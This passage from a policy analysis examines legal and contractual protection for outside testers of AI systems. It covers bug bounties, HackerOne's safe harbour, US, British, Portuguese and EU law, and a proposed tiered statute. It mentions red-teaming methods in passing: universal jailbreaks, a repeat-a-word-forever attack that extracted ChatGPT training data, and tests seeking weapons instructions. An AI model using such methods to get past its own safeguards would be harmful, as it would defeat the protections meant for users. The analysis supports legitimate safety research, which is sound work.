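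The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* uses both methods. Section 99 makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for generating intimate images of people, but offers a defence to anyone who can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent. Another defence covers work to prevent or investigate crime. Nobody has to apply for either defence in advance, but defendants have to prove their case at trial.

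### Does weapons information need a licence too?

The legal reason for licensing is much weaker for weapons information. American law generally punishes sharing instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction only if the sharer intends a crime or knows the recipient does. Nuclear weapon designs are a partial exception, because the government claims the power to restrict them even if a private person worked them out. British law is stricter and can punish people for possessing information useful to a terrorist. It accepts academic research as a reasonable excuse, but a court judges that excuse afterwards.

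The practical reason for licensing is stronger, since a complete set of instructions is dangerous no matter who holds it. But a tester can often stop before getting a complete set, because the first few lines of an answer that the chatbot should have refused to give are enough to show that the safeguard failed. With an image model, the first proof of failure may be the illegal image itself.

The rules for weapons tests could depend on how far the tests go. People who only check whether a model refuses could rely on good-faith rules, with a duty to stop and report. Those who need to know whether the full instructions would work should get approval first and use secure facilities. Governments and AI companies already invite testers to do much of that work, so a formal licence might add little beyond letting qualified testers take part without a company's invitation.

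## Promises by AI companies not to sue or suspend testers

Testers B and C mostly need protection from contract claims and account closures. An AI company could provide this without new legislation by publishing a promise tailored to its own product. Several companies have published such promises, but they wrote them mainly for people like Tester A, who find security flaws.

### How a promise changes a tester's legal position

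If a company publishes testing rules and states that it authorises tests within them, it gives up the basis for a CFAA claim against anyone who follows the rules. If the company also owns the software, the same permission removes the basis for a Section 1201 claim.

Contract claims need a separate waiver because a tester with permission to use a system may still break its terms, for example by using a false name or automated queries. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, gives researchers in its bug bounty a limited exemption from its site policies. It also promises not to take legal action or notify the police over "accidental or good faith violations" of the bounty rules, which is useful because even a careful tester can break a detailed rule by mistake.

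The company has to give permission before the test, since the Ninth Circuit refused to accept after-the-fact authorisation in the Uber case.

A promise binds only the company that makes it, so prosecutors can still bring a case and other companies can still sue. Prosecutors would struggle to prove unauthorised access, though, if the system's owner had allowed it. GitHub reduces the risk of lawsuits from third parties by sharing details of a report with an affected third party only after it commits not to take legal action against the researcher. Longpre and colleagues accept that company promises cover only civil liability, and they ask governments to write separate protection for testing that may produce illegal content.

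### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues drafted two promises for AI companies to adopt. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would make no claim against testers under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing its technical protections. It would also treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, and waive any terms of use that forbid the research. If someone else sued a tester, the company would make known that the research was done in good faith.

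The proposal is meant to cover more than security, but its sample clause on the CFAA authorises "your security research", which a company could later read narrowly. A company that adopts the text should change those words.

The second promise is a technical safe harbour. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith testers, and it would not restrict research because the work was against its interests. It would also offer independent review of research proposals, a transparent appeal against suspensions, and reinstatement for testers it had wrongly penalised. "Reasonable efforts" is weaker than an unconditional promise, probably because automated filters will always suspend some honest testers.

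Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell those testers from abusers. In the first, a company lets universities, non-profits or public bodies approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse through them. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company might accept only a few partners and leave out its critics.

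In the second, the company reviews a suspension afterwards, under published criteria and preferably with independent reviewers.

Approval in advance would suit B better. A vendor would be less likely to mistake 7,100 applications for distillation if they arrived through a university's API key. But the university would be responsible for B's conduct, so its lawyers might refuse. The vendor would also know which traffic to treat differently. An appeal process would let B stay anonymous until a suspension, but the vendor might update its model before reinstating the account.

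In return, testers would have to report flaws promptly, test only the systems the company lists, and avoid disrupting services or "harming user experience". B could breach that last duty, because recruiters are users and might waste time on invented applicants.

Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of the legal promise is that the company must not have "sole discretion" over who acted in good faith. They want testers to be able to justify their conduct, in court if necessary. A company usually decides after reading the findings, so if it alone decides, testers can't know whether they are protected until they have reported something the company may not want to hear.

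### What seven developers offered in 2024

The same paper reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, and some had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI's also covered some model safety research. Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester was acting in good faith.

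Testers who lost an account could expect little explanation. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing their policies, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Using a downloadable model also carried some risk, because Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the model's outputs were used in intellectual property litigation.

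Nearly a year later, in February 2025, Stanford HAI still found no major developer with comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

### What the largest companies offer now

Companies now pay for some safety findings, but in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test one.

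**OpenAI.** In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, and ways to evade OpenAI's account controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological threats. Bias is not listed. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". C's transcript might meet that test, but bias often has no discrete fix. The programme could therefore reward someone for showing how to evade a suspension, but not for using the same method to collect evidence of bias.

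A company can protect research that it does not pay for. In the July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from rewards because model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". But it promised a safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed the rules, and gave those rules priority over its other agreements. If it still applies, this wording is the most useful for B and C in any of the five companies' schemes. In June 2026 OpenAI's disclosure page referred researchers to the bounty programme for detailed rules and contained no safe harbour of its own.

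The 2024 rules also required testers to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had called OpenAI's non-disclosure requirement "shortsighted" in an interview with the journalist Culafi. She argued that the public should know about any issues the company chose not to fix.

Anthropic's public bounty rules, posted in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and ask people to email such problems instead. The safe harbour protects vulnerability research that Anthropic decides, in its "sole determination", has followed the rules. A tester could therefore email Anthropic a transcript of harmful output without a clear promise that the company won't sue or suspend them for how they obtained it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February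 2025, also excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of models.

Anthropic's bounty rules don't cover bias, and they would be awkward for bias testers even if they did. They forbid tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic" and require testers to identify themselves by adding their HackerOne name to each request. Anthropic supports publication in principle but asks testers to wait for its written confirmation before publishing.

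Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate scheme that pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful questions, if it reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to a model for testing but must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed. That secrecy is easier to defend for biological threats than it would be for hiring bias.

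People outside the scheme can report universal jailbreaks through a form, and Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, invites reports of biased outputs. Such invitations are of little use if nobody replies. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, relays one researcher's complaint that the company had not answered emails about a jailbreak that still worked, though this rests on the researcher's account alone.

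Google, Microsoft and Meta also separate security reports from content reports. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google defended excluding jailbreaks but said it was reconsidering the programme's scope. When it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, it still directed content complaints to the feedback tools in its products. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant pays for attacks that affect other users' security, not for offensive answers that only the tester sees. Meta has taken reports of risky Llama outputs through a feedback form separate from its security bounty.

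Google had reason to be cautious, because its staff may be unable to tell whether a report is wrong or describes a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 1% of attempts, they would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). OpenAI avoids this problem for prompt injection by requiring an attack to work at least half the time. A similar threshold for harmful advice would exclude serious flaws, since a chatbot that gives such advice in 1% of 10,000 conversations with distressed teenagers does so 100 times.

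The table compares the schemes. Meta's terms on good faith date from 2024.

| | Jailbreaks | Bias and harmful content | Publication | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private campaigns only | Bias not listed; other harms case by case | After OpenAI authorises it, under the 2024 rules | OpenAI sets rewards |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats, by application | Reports welcome, but outside the bounty | After written confirmation; stricter for jailbreaks | Anthropic alone, including on good faith |
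| Google | Out of scope | Product feedback | After time for a fix | Google sets rewards |
| Microsoft | Only with a security effect on others | Product feedback | After a fix | Microsoft sets rewards |
| Meta | Outside the security bounty | Feedback form | After time for a fix | Meta alone, including on good faith |

Testers can also join authorised projects. Johnson reported that OpenAI commissions work from a network of red teamers it has vetted, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. These projects remove much of the legal risk, but the organiser chooses what people test.

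Bounties can cover bias, as Twitter's did in 2021 when it invited people to find bias in an algorithm it had used to crop photographs. The winner showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter had published the code, so entrants could run thousands of comparisons without risking suspension of their accounts. The contest was small, with a first prize of $3,500, and few companies would publish a commercial hiring model for the same purpose.

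### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January 2026, is the closest thing to an industry standard. Companies that run bug-reporting programmes through HackerOne can adopt it alongside or instead of the firm's older promise for security research. The main clauses of the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* are as follows.

| Subject | What the company promises | Main limit |
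|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | To treat good-faith AI research as authorised | Covers only systems the company owns or controls, and research reported while the programme is active |
| Terms of service | To exempt testers from terms that would interfere with the research | Applies "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action | Not to sue or report testers, even for bypassing technical protections | Does not bind anyone else |
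| Claims by others | To make known that the research was in good faith | Only if the tester asks and the company has the information |

The definition of good-faith research is broader than the Justice Department's. It covers testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" and drops the requirement that this be the tester's sole purpose. HackerOne's guidance on the two promises, *Safe Harbor*, mentions unintended outputs and ways to bypass a model's safety measures, so harmful-output testing is clearly included.

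Neither text mentions bias, but "unintended outcome" probably covers it. Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, reads the framework that way. A vendor could still object that its tool ranks people as intended, for instance by preferring candidates without career breaks, even if this hurts women. B could answer that the ranking is a "flaw", which need not be unintended.

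Testers must use their findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. They may not copy the system to create a competing product, so a company can exclude distillers without excluding B.

The statement does not name who decides whether a test was in good faith. The guidance says the company should not decide alone, and that the two sides should look to best practices and standards if they disagree. It also opposes withdrawing protection retroactively. Both points answer Longpre and colleagues' main concern, but they would protect testers more reliably if they were in the promise itself.

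The statement also does not promise to keep accounts open, so HackerOne's framework is a legal safe harbour but not a technical one. A company that has waived a term has less reason to suspend someone for breaking it, but may still close the account for another reason.

The largest uncertainty is whether companies adopt the AI safe harbour. New programmes include the security promise by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI one. HackerOne (2026) listed no adopters in its launch announcement. It named Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbour field was blank in the record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy. None of the five companies in the comparison appears to have publicly adopted the AI promise.

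HackerOne has a commercial interest in the framework because it sells bug bounties and AI red teaming, and companies that authorise more testing may buy more of both. Enderle expects other security firms to earn money from it too, for example by certifying systems tested under the framework. Companies, not testers, pay HackerOne, which may explain why the framework asks companies to give up lawsuits but not control over accounts.

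### Why promises are weakest for unwelcome findings

Companies can write a promise for a particular product and correct it quickly when it fails. OpenAI widened its promise after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, while the Copyright Office took more than a year to refuse the exemption for AI testing.

AI companies can withdraw a promise as quickly as they make it. Anthropic may change its bounty policy at any time, although the old terms continue to apply to vulnerabilities that testers have already disclosed. That exception doesn't cover someone halfway through a long bias test who has disclosed nothing yet. A new owner may also treat researchers differently. In 2021 Twitter paid people to find bias, but after Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X, the company sued non-profits that studied hate speech on the platform.

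The rewards companies offer suggest that they want reports of security flaws more than reports of discrimination. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum payment for an exceptional security flaw to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). No comparable public reward exists for showing that a model discriminates. Such a finding is harder to verify and fix, and it could become evidence against the company.

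Harmful-output findings can also cause losses for a company. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Anthropic returned the model to service with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A company facing such losses has equally strong reasons to want reports and to control when anyone else sees them.

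Officials have also put less pressure on companies to protect safety research than security research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress encourages bounties and protections for security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

### The three testers under HackerOne's terms

Suppose that the companies behind all three products had adopted HackerOne's statement, the best current text for testers apart from its silence on accounts.

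Under the promise, the company could not sue Tester A for finding the leak, provided A reported it, took no more data than necessary and did not demand money. A might also receive a security bounty for the report. The promise would not bind the customer whose data leaked, so A would still have to handle that data carefully.

Tester C would gain nearly as much. A chatbot that encourages someone posing as a teenager to self-harm has produced an unintended outcome, and C's findings would help protect the chatbot's users. The company would probably have to waive its rule against giving a false age. It could still close C's account, but C may need only one conversation for the test. If the bounty programme added a confidentiality rule, C might have to choose between keeping the protection and warning parents promptly.

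Tester B would remain the most exposed. The vendor would probably have to waive its terms on invented identities and multiple accounts, but could still stop the test by closing those accounts after 200 applications. If B applied through a job site, the vendor's promise would not bind the site or the employers using it. B also wants to help applicants, whereas the statement refers to the system and "those who use" it. If B planned to give the results to rejected applicants for a discrimination claim, the vendor could argue that B's primary aim was not to make the system safer.

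## How a legal safe harbour could be written

Company promises leave B the most exposed, but a government can bind even companies that would refuse to make them. In the United States, prosecutors could extend their charging policy to cover bias and harmful-output testing, Congress could pass a statute, and states could change their own criminal and contract law. A regulator could also order companies to give access to researchers it has approved, as European regulators can for social media data.

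### A wider charging policy

HackerOne has asked for the smallest of these changes. In its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (April 16, 2024), the company urged the Justice Department to extend the department's 2022 policy on security research to good-faith red teaming for "non-security harms". HackerOne gave bias, toxic content and misinformation as examples of what testers look for. Extortion and "exfiltrating large volumes of data" would still count as bad faith.

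The Department could make this change by editing its manual for prosecutors, and a later administration could reverse it in the same way. The change would remove only the threat of federal charges under the CFAA. It would help B and C most after a demand to stop, when they could rely on good faith as security researchers already can.

The exclusion for large volumes of data should be worded to cover only other people's data. Otherwise, a hostile prosecutor could apply it to B's 7,100 scores, even though they are the tool's answers to applications B invented.

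In October 2024, HackerOne (2024) praised the Department for supporting protection for AI research. A year later, HackerOne told the White House science office that "no action has yet been taken" to extend it, and asked the office to lead a cross-agency effort. The Department does not appear to have widened the policy since.

### An Act of Congress

Only Congress could remove all the main federal risks at once. The CFAA lets companies sue over the same acts it makes crimes, so an amendment exempting good-faith testing from those offences would stop both prosecutions and lawsuits. Congress could also amend Section 1201 and override conflicting state law. Undoing the protection would take another Act, although courts could narrow it by interpretation.

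The safe harbour needs a separate clause on contracts, and the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 is a useful model. It voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews, including a "performance assessment" of a product. A company would therefore probably struggle to enforce such a term against a customer who published an accurate bias report. But the Act does not cover how customers test, so B could still be liable for using invented identities. Congress would also have to void terms that forbid the testing itself.

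The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate bill on social media that Congress never passed, went further on methods. Its safe harbour would have covered automated data collection and accounts created for research. Researchers would have had to protect users' privacy and avoid materially burdening the platform. Both conditions would suit B if the law extended them to hiring tools and chatbots.

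Even this bill would have done little for a tester whose account the company had closed. To protect such testers, Congress would have to forbid companies from suspending accounts because of protected testing. Companies would object to keeping customers they distrust, and the law would need to let them suspend accounts temporarily while they checked for abuse.

### State law

State law can't protect anyone from a federal charge or a claim under Section 1201. But contract law is mostly state law, so a state legislature could void the terms that B and C are most likely to break. California could do the most, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally apply California law to American customers. The legislature could later repeal the protection, or Congress could override it.

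Washington State's 2016 cybercrime law is a good model for computer crime statutes. Its definition of access without authorisation excludes both "white hat security research" and access that merely breaches terms of service. The first exclusion helps A, and the second may help B and C, even though the legislature was not thinking about AI.

Recent state laws on advanced AI have not built on this. Disclose.io reviewed ten state bills in August 2026 for *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of them. The bills came from seven states, and four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York.

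Disclose.io also saw an indirect risk. The laws require large developers to plan for catastrophes, which most of the bills define as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Ordinary security tests fall far below that threshold, but developers have to act before a catastrophe happens, so they restrict the AI abilities that might lead to one. Their filters may then block a legitimate researcher's request for help with a scan. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and notes that companies were refusing such requests before the bills existed.

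Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack. Disclose.io points out that this is only a definition, because nothing forbids a developer from treating the test as misuse.

Connecticut's definition would be a poor model for protecting people who test the AI itself, because outside testers usually have no specific authorisation. The bills also concern catastrophes, so they have little relevance to B's hiring tool.

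### Approved researchers under Article 40

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give data to researchers approved by a regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure and that they need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to fundamental rights. They must also publish their results free of charge.

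The regulator in the country where the platform is established grants access, and can end it if the researcher stops meeting the conditions. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then decides. A separate rule covers data that is public on the platform, and extends to non-profit groups as well as universities. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

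Article 40 makes the company hand over data, so the researcher has permission for that particular use and needs no defence for it, but it does not give researchers general immunity. This would help B only in some cases. LinkedIn is one of the designated platforms, so a university researcher could ask for data on how its systems rank real candidates. But real candidates differ in many ways besides their names, and Article 40 does not entitle anyone to submit matched fictitious ones.

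C could use it only for a chatbot that the Commission has designated as a very large service. Records of real conversations might then show how often teenagers receive harmful advice, which C's single transcript can't show. Those records would also be extremely private, so a regulator might refuse access.

A version for AI could require companies to provide test accounts instead of data, with higher query limits and no automatic suspensions. That would solve B's largest problem, but it would exclude anyone the regulator had not approved, including most journalists and hobbyists.

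### Portugal's defence for security researchers

Portugal has gone further than the United States by writing a defence into its criminal law. Decree-Law 125/2025, published on December 4, 2025, added Article 8.º-A, "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity", to the country's cybercrime law. The decree came into force on April 3, 2026 (ECIJA, *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal*, 2026). The defence covers illegal access and illegal interception (CyberMaterial, *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law For Researchers*, 2025).

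The researcher has to meet every condition:

- **Purpose.** The researcher must act only to find vulnerabilities and improve cybersecurity. This excludes B, unless a court is willing to call discrimination a vulnerability, and it probably excludes C too.
- **Money.** The researcher must not seek improper financial gain. An ordinary salary is acceptable, but demanding payment for a report is not.
- **Proportionality.** The researcher must do no more than the purpose requires, and must not disrupt the service, damage data or harm anyone.
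- **Methods.** The law bans some techniques outright, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft, malware and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information.
- **Personal data.** The researcher must not breach data protection law or copy data without need. A could probably keep the evidence of one leaked record, but not a collection of them.
- **Reporting.** The researcher must report the flaw immediately and otherwise keep it confidential.
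- **Deletion.** The researcher must delete any data within 10 days after the flaw is fixed.

Accounts differ on whom researchers must report to under Portugal's cybercrime law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* names the system's owner and the data protection regulator. *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) lists the owner, the holder of any data and the national cybersecurity authority. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* also includes that authority. The accounts that include the cybersecurity authority are probably right, given that the law concerns cybercrime.

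Several conditions would work badly for bias testing even if Portugal widened the purpose. A recruiter who reads one of B's invented applications might count as a victim of social engineering. Soon after the vendor claimed to have fixed the bias, the deletion rule would force B to destroy the scores that prove it, so nobody could check whether the fix had worked.

Article 8.º-A also removes only criminal liability, so companies can still sue for breach of contract and close accounts. The Portuguese legislature can amend or repeal the defence.

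### Reform of Britain's Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main hacking law, has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government wanted to create one for researchers who met "certain safeguards". In February 2026 the opposition was still pressing for a formal review of whether a defence was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

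*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (The Record, May 2026) describes a proposed legal defence with very strict safeguards, based on accounts from people briefed on the plans. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not confirm that it was real. They would have to do the work personally, and it was unclear whether using an AI agent would count. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people held that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector.

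The government was reportedly worried that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that tying protection to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Industry groups said that countries with less restrictive laws had reported no difficulty prosecuting criminals.

On December 9, 2026, the government repeated its promise of a statutory defence that would let security companies test organisations' defences "without fear of prosecution" (Cabinet Office, *Security Minister issues Call to Action*, 2026). Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan does not specify who would qualify or which safeguards would apply, so the terms described in May may have changed. The government intends to legislate through a National Security Bill but had not yet published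 it, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

Nothing in these plans suggests that the defence would cover bias or harmful-output testing. An earlier proposal might have covered it. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the Act, quotes an amendment that would have protected anyone whose actions were "justified as being in the public interest". A court could apply those words to B as easily as to A, but they are so vague that neither could be confident of protection before starting.

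### Does any law protect outside safety testers?

No American, British or Portuguese law appears to give general protection to outsiders who test AI for bias or harmful outputs. The exceptions are narrow. For example, Arkansas has one for tests involving child abuse images, and Britain has an unfinished scheme for authorising testers. California's law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but not outsiders.

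The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, to help makers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for their tests or findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

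In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The word "technically" matters because it covers suspending an account, which the American and Portuguese protections do not. But the code is voluntary and deals with severe risks such as weapons and loss of control over AI. Companies also choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish. The code is therefore more useful as a source of wording than as protection for B.

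### Who qualifies, and for what

A safe harbour could protect either people with certain credentials or anyone who behaves in a certain way. Credentials are easy to check, and they may be necessary when a test produces something dangerous. For other tests, requiring them excludes too many useful people. Webster, who studied hiring bias as an independent researcher, would not meet Article 40's affiliation requirement or the British accreditation requirement.

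A statute could define the protected purpose by combining NTIA's list (bias, discrimination, infringement and harmful outputs) with existing law. For bias, it could refer to the traits that discrimination law protects. For harmful outputs, it could cover content that the company's own policy forbids, plus content that creates a serious risk of injury. The injury test would stop a company from narrowing the protection by rewriting its policy.

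The purpose requirement should use "primarily" rather than "solely", because B may also want to help rejected applicants bring a claim. The safe harbour should still exclude anyone who uses the outputs to train a competing model or demands money for silence.

The safe harbour should also say that testers may use invented identities. It could still forbid them to deceive a person into handing over a password or private data. This would prevent most of what Portugal's ban on social engineering is meant to prevent, while allowing B's invented applicants and C's invented teenager.

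### Volume and dangerous outputs

If the law lets testers send as many queries as they need to establish a flaw, the number allowed depends on how small a flaw they want to find. B needs about 7,100 applications to detect a gap of three points. Someone who claimed to be looking for a gap of 0.3 points would need about 730,000, almost five times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's distillation campaign.

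A drafter might therefore set a smallest gap worth testing for, but the four-fifths rule of thumb in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines would be too strict a limit. It treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination, so if men receive call-backs 30% of the time, the threshold for women is 24%. B could reliably detect that gap with about 1,700 applications in total, but the gap B suspects is smaller and could still affect thousands of real applicants.

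It would be better to ask for a written calculation only when a test exceeds a fixed number of queries, say 20,000. Testers should also pay the normal price and spread out their queries. If B sent 7,100 applications over 30 days, that would be about 237 a day, which a large vendor would hardly notice.

The British idea of stopping at the first sign of a flaw makes more sense for testing dangerous outputs than for security research, because the opening lines of a weapons recipe already prove the failure. The tester could keep a short redacted sample as evidence and delete the rest.

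The same rule would make a bias test less reliable. Bias appears only in the totals, so B would have to keep checking the results to know when to stop. If the tool is fair, and B checks for a significant gap after each tenth of the sample and stops at the first one, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. A bias tester should choose the sample size in advance and normally test the whole sample.

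The 2024 proposal's rule for personal data (stop, report and delete) could apply to every kind of test, with an exception that lets A keep a redacted screenshot as proof.

### Flaw reports, notice and publication

Security researchers normally use coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it and giving them time to do so before publishing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adapts this practice to AI and proposes a standard flaw report that identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and the policy it breaks, and gives enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. If a flaw appears only across many outputs, the report should include statistical evidence.

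A standard reporting form would address some of the companies' complaints about noise. B would have to state the sample size and include all the scores, so a vendor could quickly see whether the claim rested on 200 applications or 7,100. The law could protect only testers who submit a complete report, as long as they did not lose protection for honest mistakes on the form.

Many AI flaws affect more than one company, since a jailbreak may work on several models and dozens of products may use the same model. A tester who warns only one company leaves the others exposed, but a tester working alone might not know which products contain the model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* therefore proposes a coordination centre that would pass reports to everyone affected. The tester would file one report, and the centre could set a common publication date.

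Researchers have already done something similar on their own. In 2023 a group that included Google researchers found that ChatGPT released parts of its training data when asked to repeat a word forever. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, which gave the company time to respond. Warning more companies is riskier because each additional recipient might leak the method, so the centre should tell companies only what they need to protect their own products.

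Telling the vendor about a bias test in advance could spoil it. The safe harbour could instead require the researcher to deposit a dated plan with a university or regulator, which would keep it sealed until the test ended. If the vendor then accused the researcher of distillation (using the model's outputs to train another model), the researcher could use the plan to show the test's purpose. The plan would also stop the researcher from changing the question after seeing the results.

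B has little reason to delay publication for long, but one or two weeks would let the vendor point out errors. C should report at once and could publish a redacted transcript soon afterwards. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions justifies a longer delay. If the companies still have no fix when the delay ends, the tester could disclose that the safeguard fails without publishing the method.

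### Who judges good faith, and who has to prove it

Courts are too slow to judge whether a tester acted in good faith when the tester's account has been closed. The Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge a suspension before a certified independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform and can take 90 days. By then, B's vendor may have changed its model. An American body would need to decide within a week or two and be able to order the company to restore the account temporarily.

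The burden of proof may matter as much as the definition. The amendment that the CyberUp Campaign quotes would have required the accused to prove that the public interest justified their actions, which would be hard for a hobbyist without records. For some British terrorism offences, the accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. B's sealed plan would be enough to raise a defence of good faith under a similar rule.

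Testers who are sued need a way to get weak claims dismissed early, as well as a fair burden of proof, because legal costs can ruin them even if they win. California's law against lawsuits that suppress public debate requires the plaintiff to show early that the claim could succeed. If the plaintiff can't, the court dismisses the claim and normally orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. In 2024 a judge used this law to dismiss X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and X later appealed. A federal safe harbour could give every good-faith tester the same procedure.

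### A tiered design

The same conditions would not suit both B's test and a weapons test, so a statute could impose stricter duties for more dangerous outputs.

| | Bias tests | Ordinary harmful-output tests | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Matched job applications | A supposed teenager asks about self-harm | Requests for weapons instructions or attack code |
| Who may test | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone may check for refusals; only approved testers may seek full instructions |
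| Volume | Enough to detect the bias, with a written calculation for large tests | Enough to show the flaw and how often it occurs | Stop once the safeguard has clearly failed |
| Output | Keep every score | Keep transcripts, but redact them before publishing | Keep a short redacted sample and delete the rest |
| Notice to the company | After the test | Promptly | Immediately, and to other affected companies |
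| Publication | After a week or two | Soon after the report | Findings after an agreed delay; method only when it is safe |

Illegal images would stay outside this design, under a separate licensing scheme.

Tiers have drawbacks. A hobbyist without a lawyer may not know which column applies, and a single answer to a prompt about household chemicals could move a test from the middle column to the last. Companies would have an incentive to call embarrassing tests dangerous. Officials might also keep adding subjects to the strictest tier, since they would be blamed more for a disaster than for research that never happened. An approved group can also become very small, as in Britain's plan to protect about 300 people.

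Clear duties may protect testers better than a single rule requiring reasonable care. Under the single rule, testers would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable for a weapons test, and cautious people might avoid such tests altogether. However, the single rule would be easier to read and harder for officials to tighten.

The drafting can remove some of the complexity. The light conditions could apply by default, and the strict ones only when a tester sets out to obtain dangerous material or sees it. A tester who came across such material by accident would keep the protection by stopping and reporting it. The company would have to prove that the material was dangerous. The statute could list the few subjects that count, and the list could expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it.

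Testers who want complete weapons instructions from a model would still need approval. That requirement seems acceptable if the approving body is independent, gives reasons for refusals and has no power over anyone else's tests.

### The three testers under each route

The table assumes that each tester is in the relevant country, acts carefully and reports what they find. The row for Congress assumes the tiered statute, including the clauses on contracts and accounts.

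| Route | Tester A (data leak) | Tester B (hiring bias) | Tester C (self-harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider charging policy | Little change, because the 2022 policy already covers security research | Could rely on good faith after a demand to stop; contract claims and account closure remain | Same gain as B, but less likely to need it |
| Act of Congress | Protected from charges and lawsuits if A stops once the leak is clear | Protected from lawsuits, and can finish the test | Protected from lawsuits, and can publish a redacted transcript |
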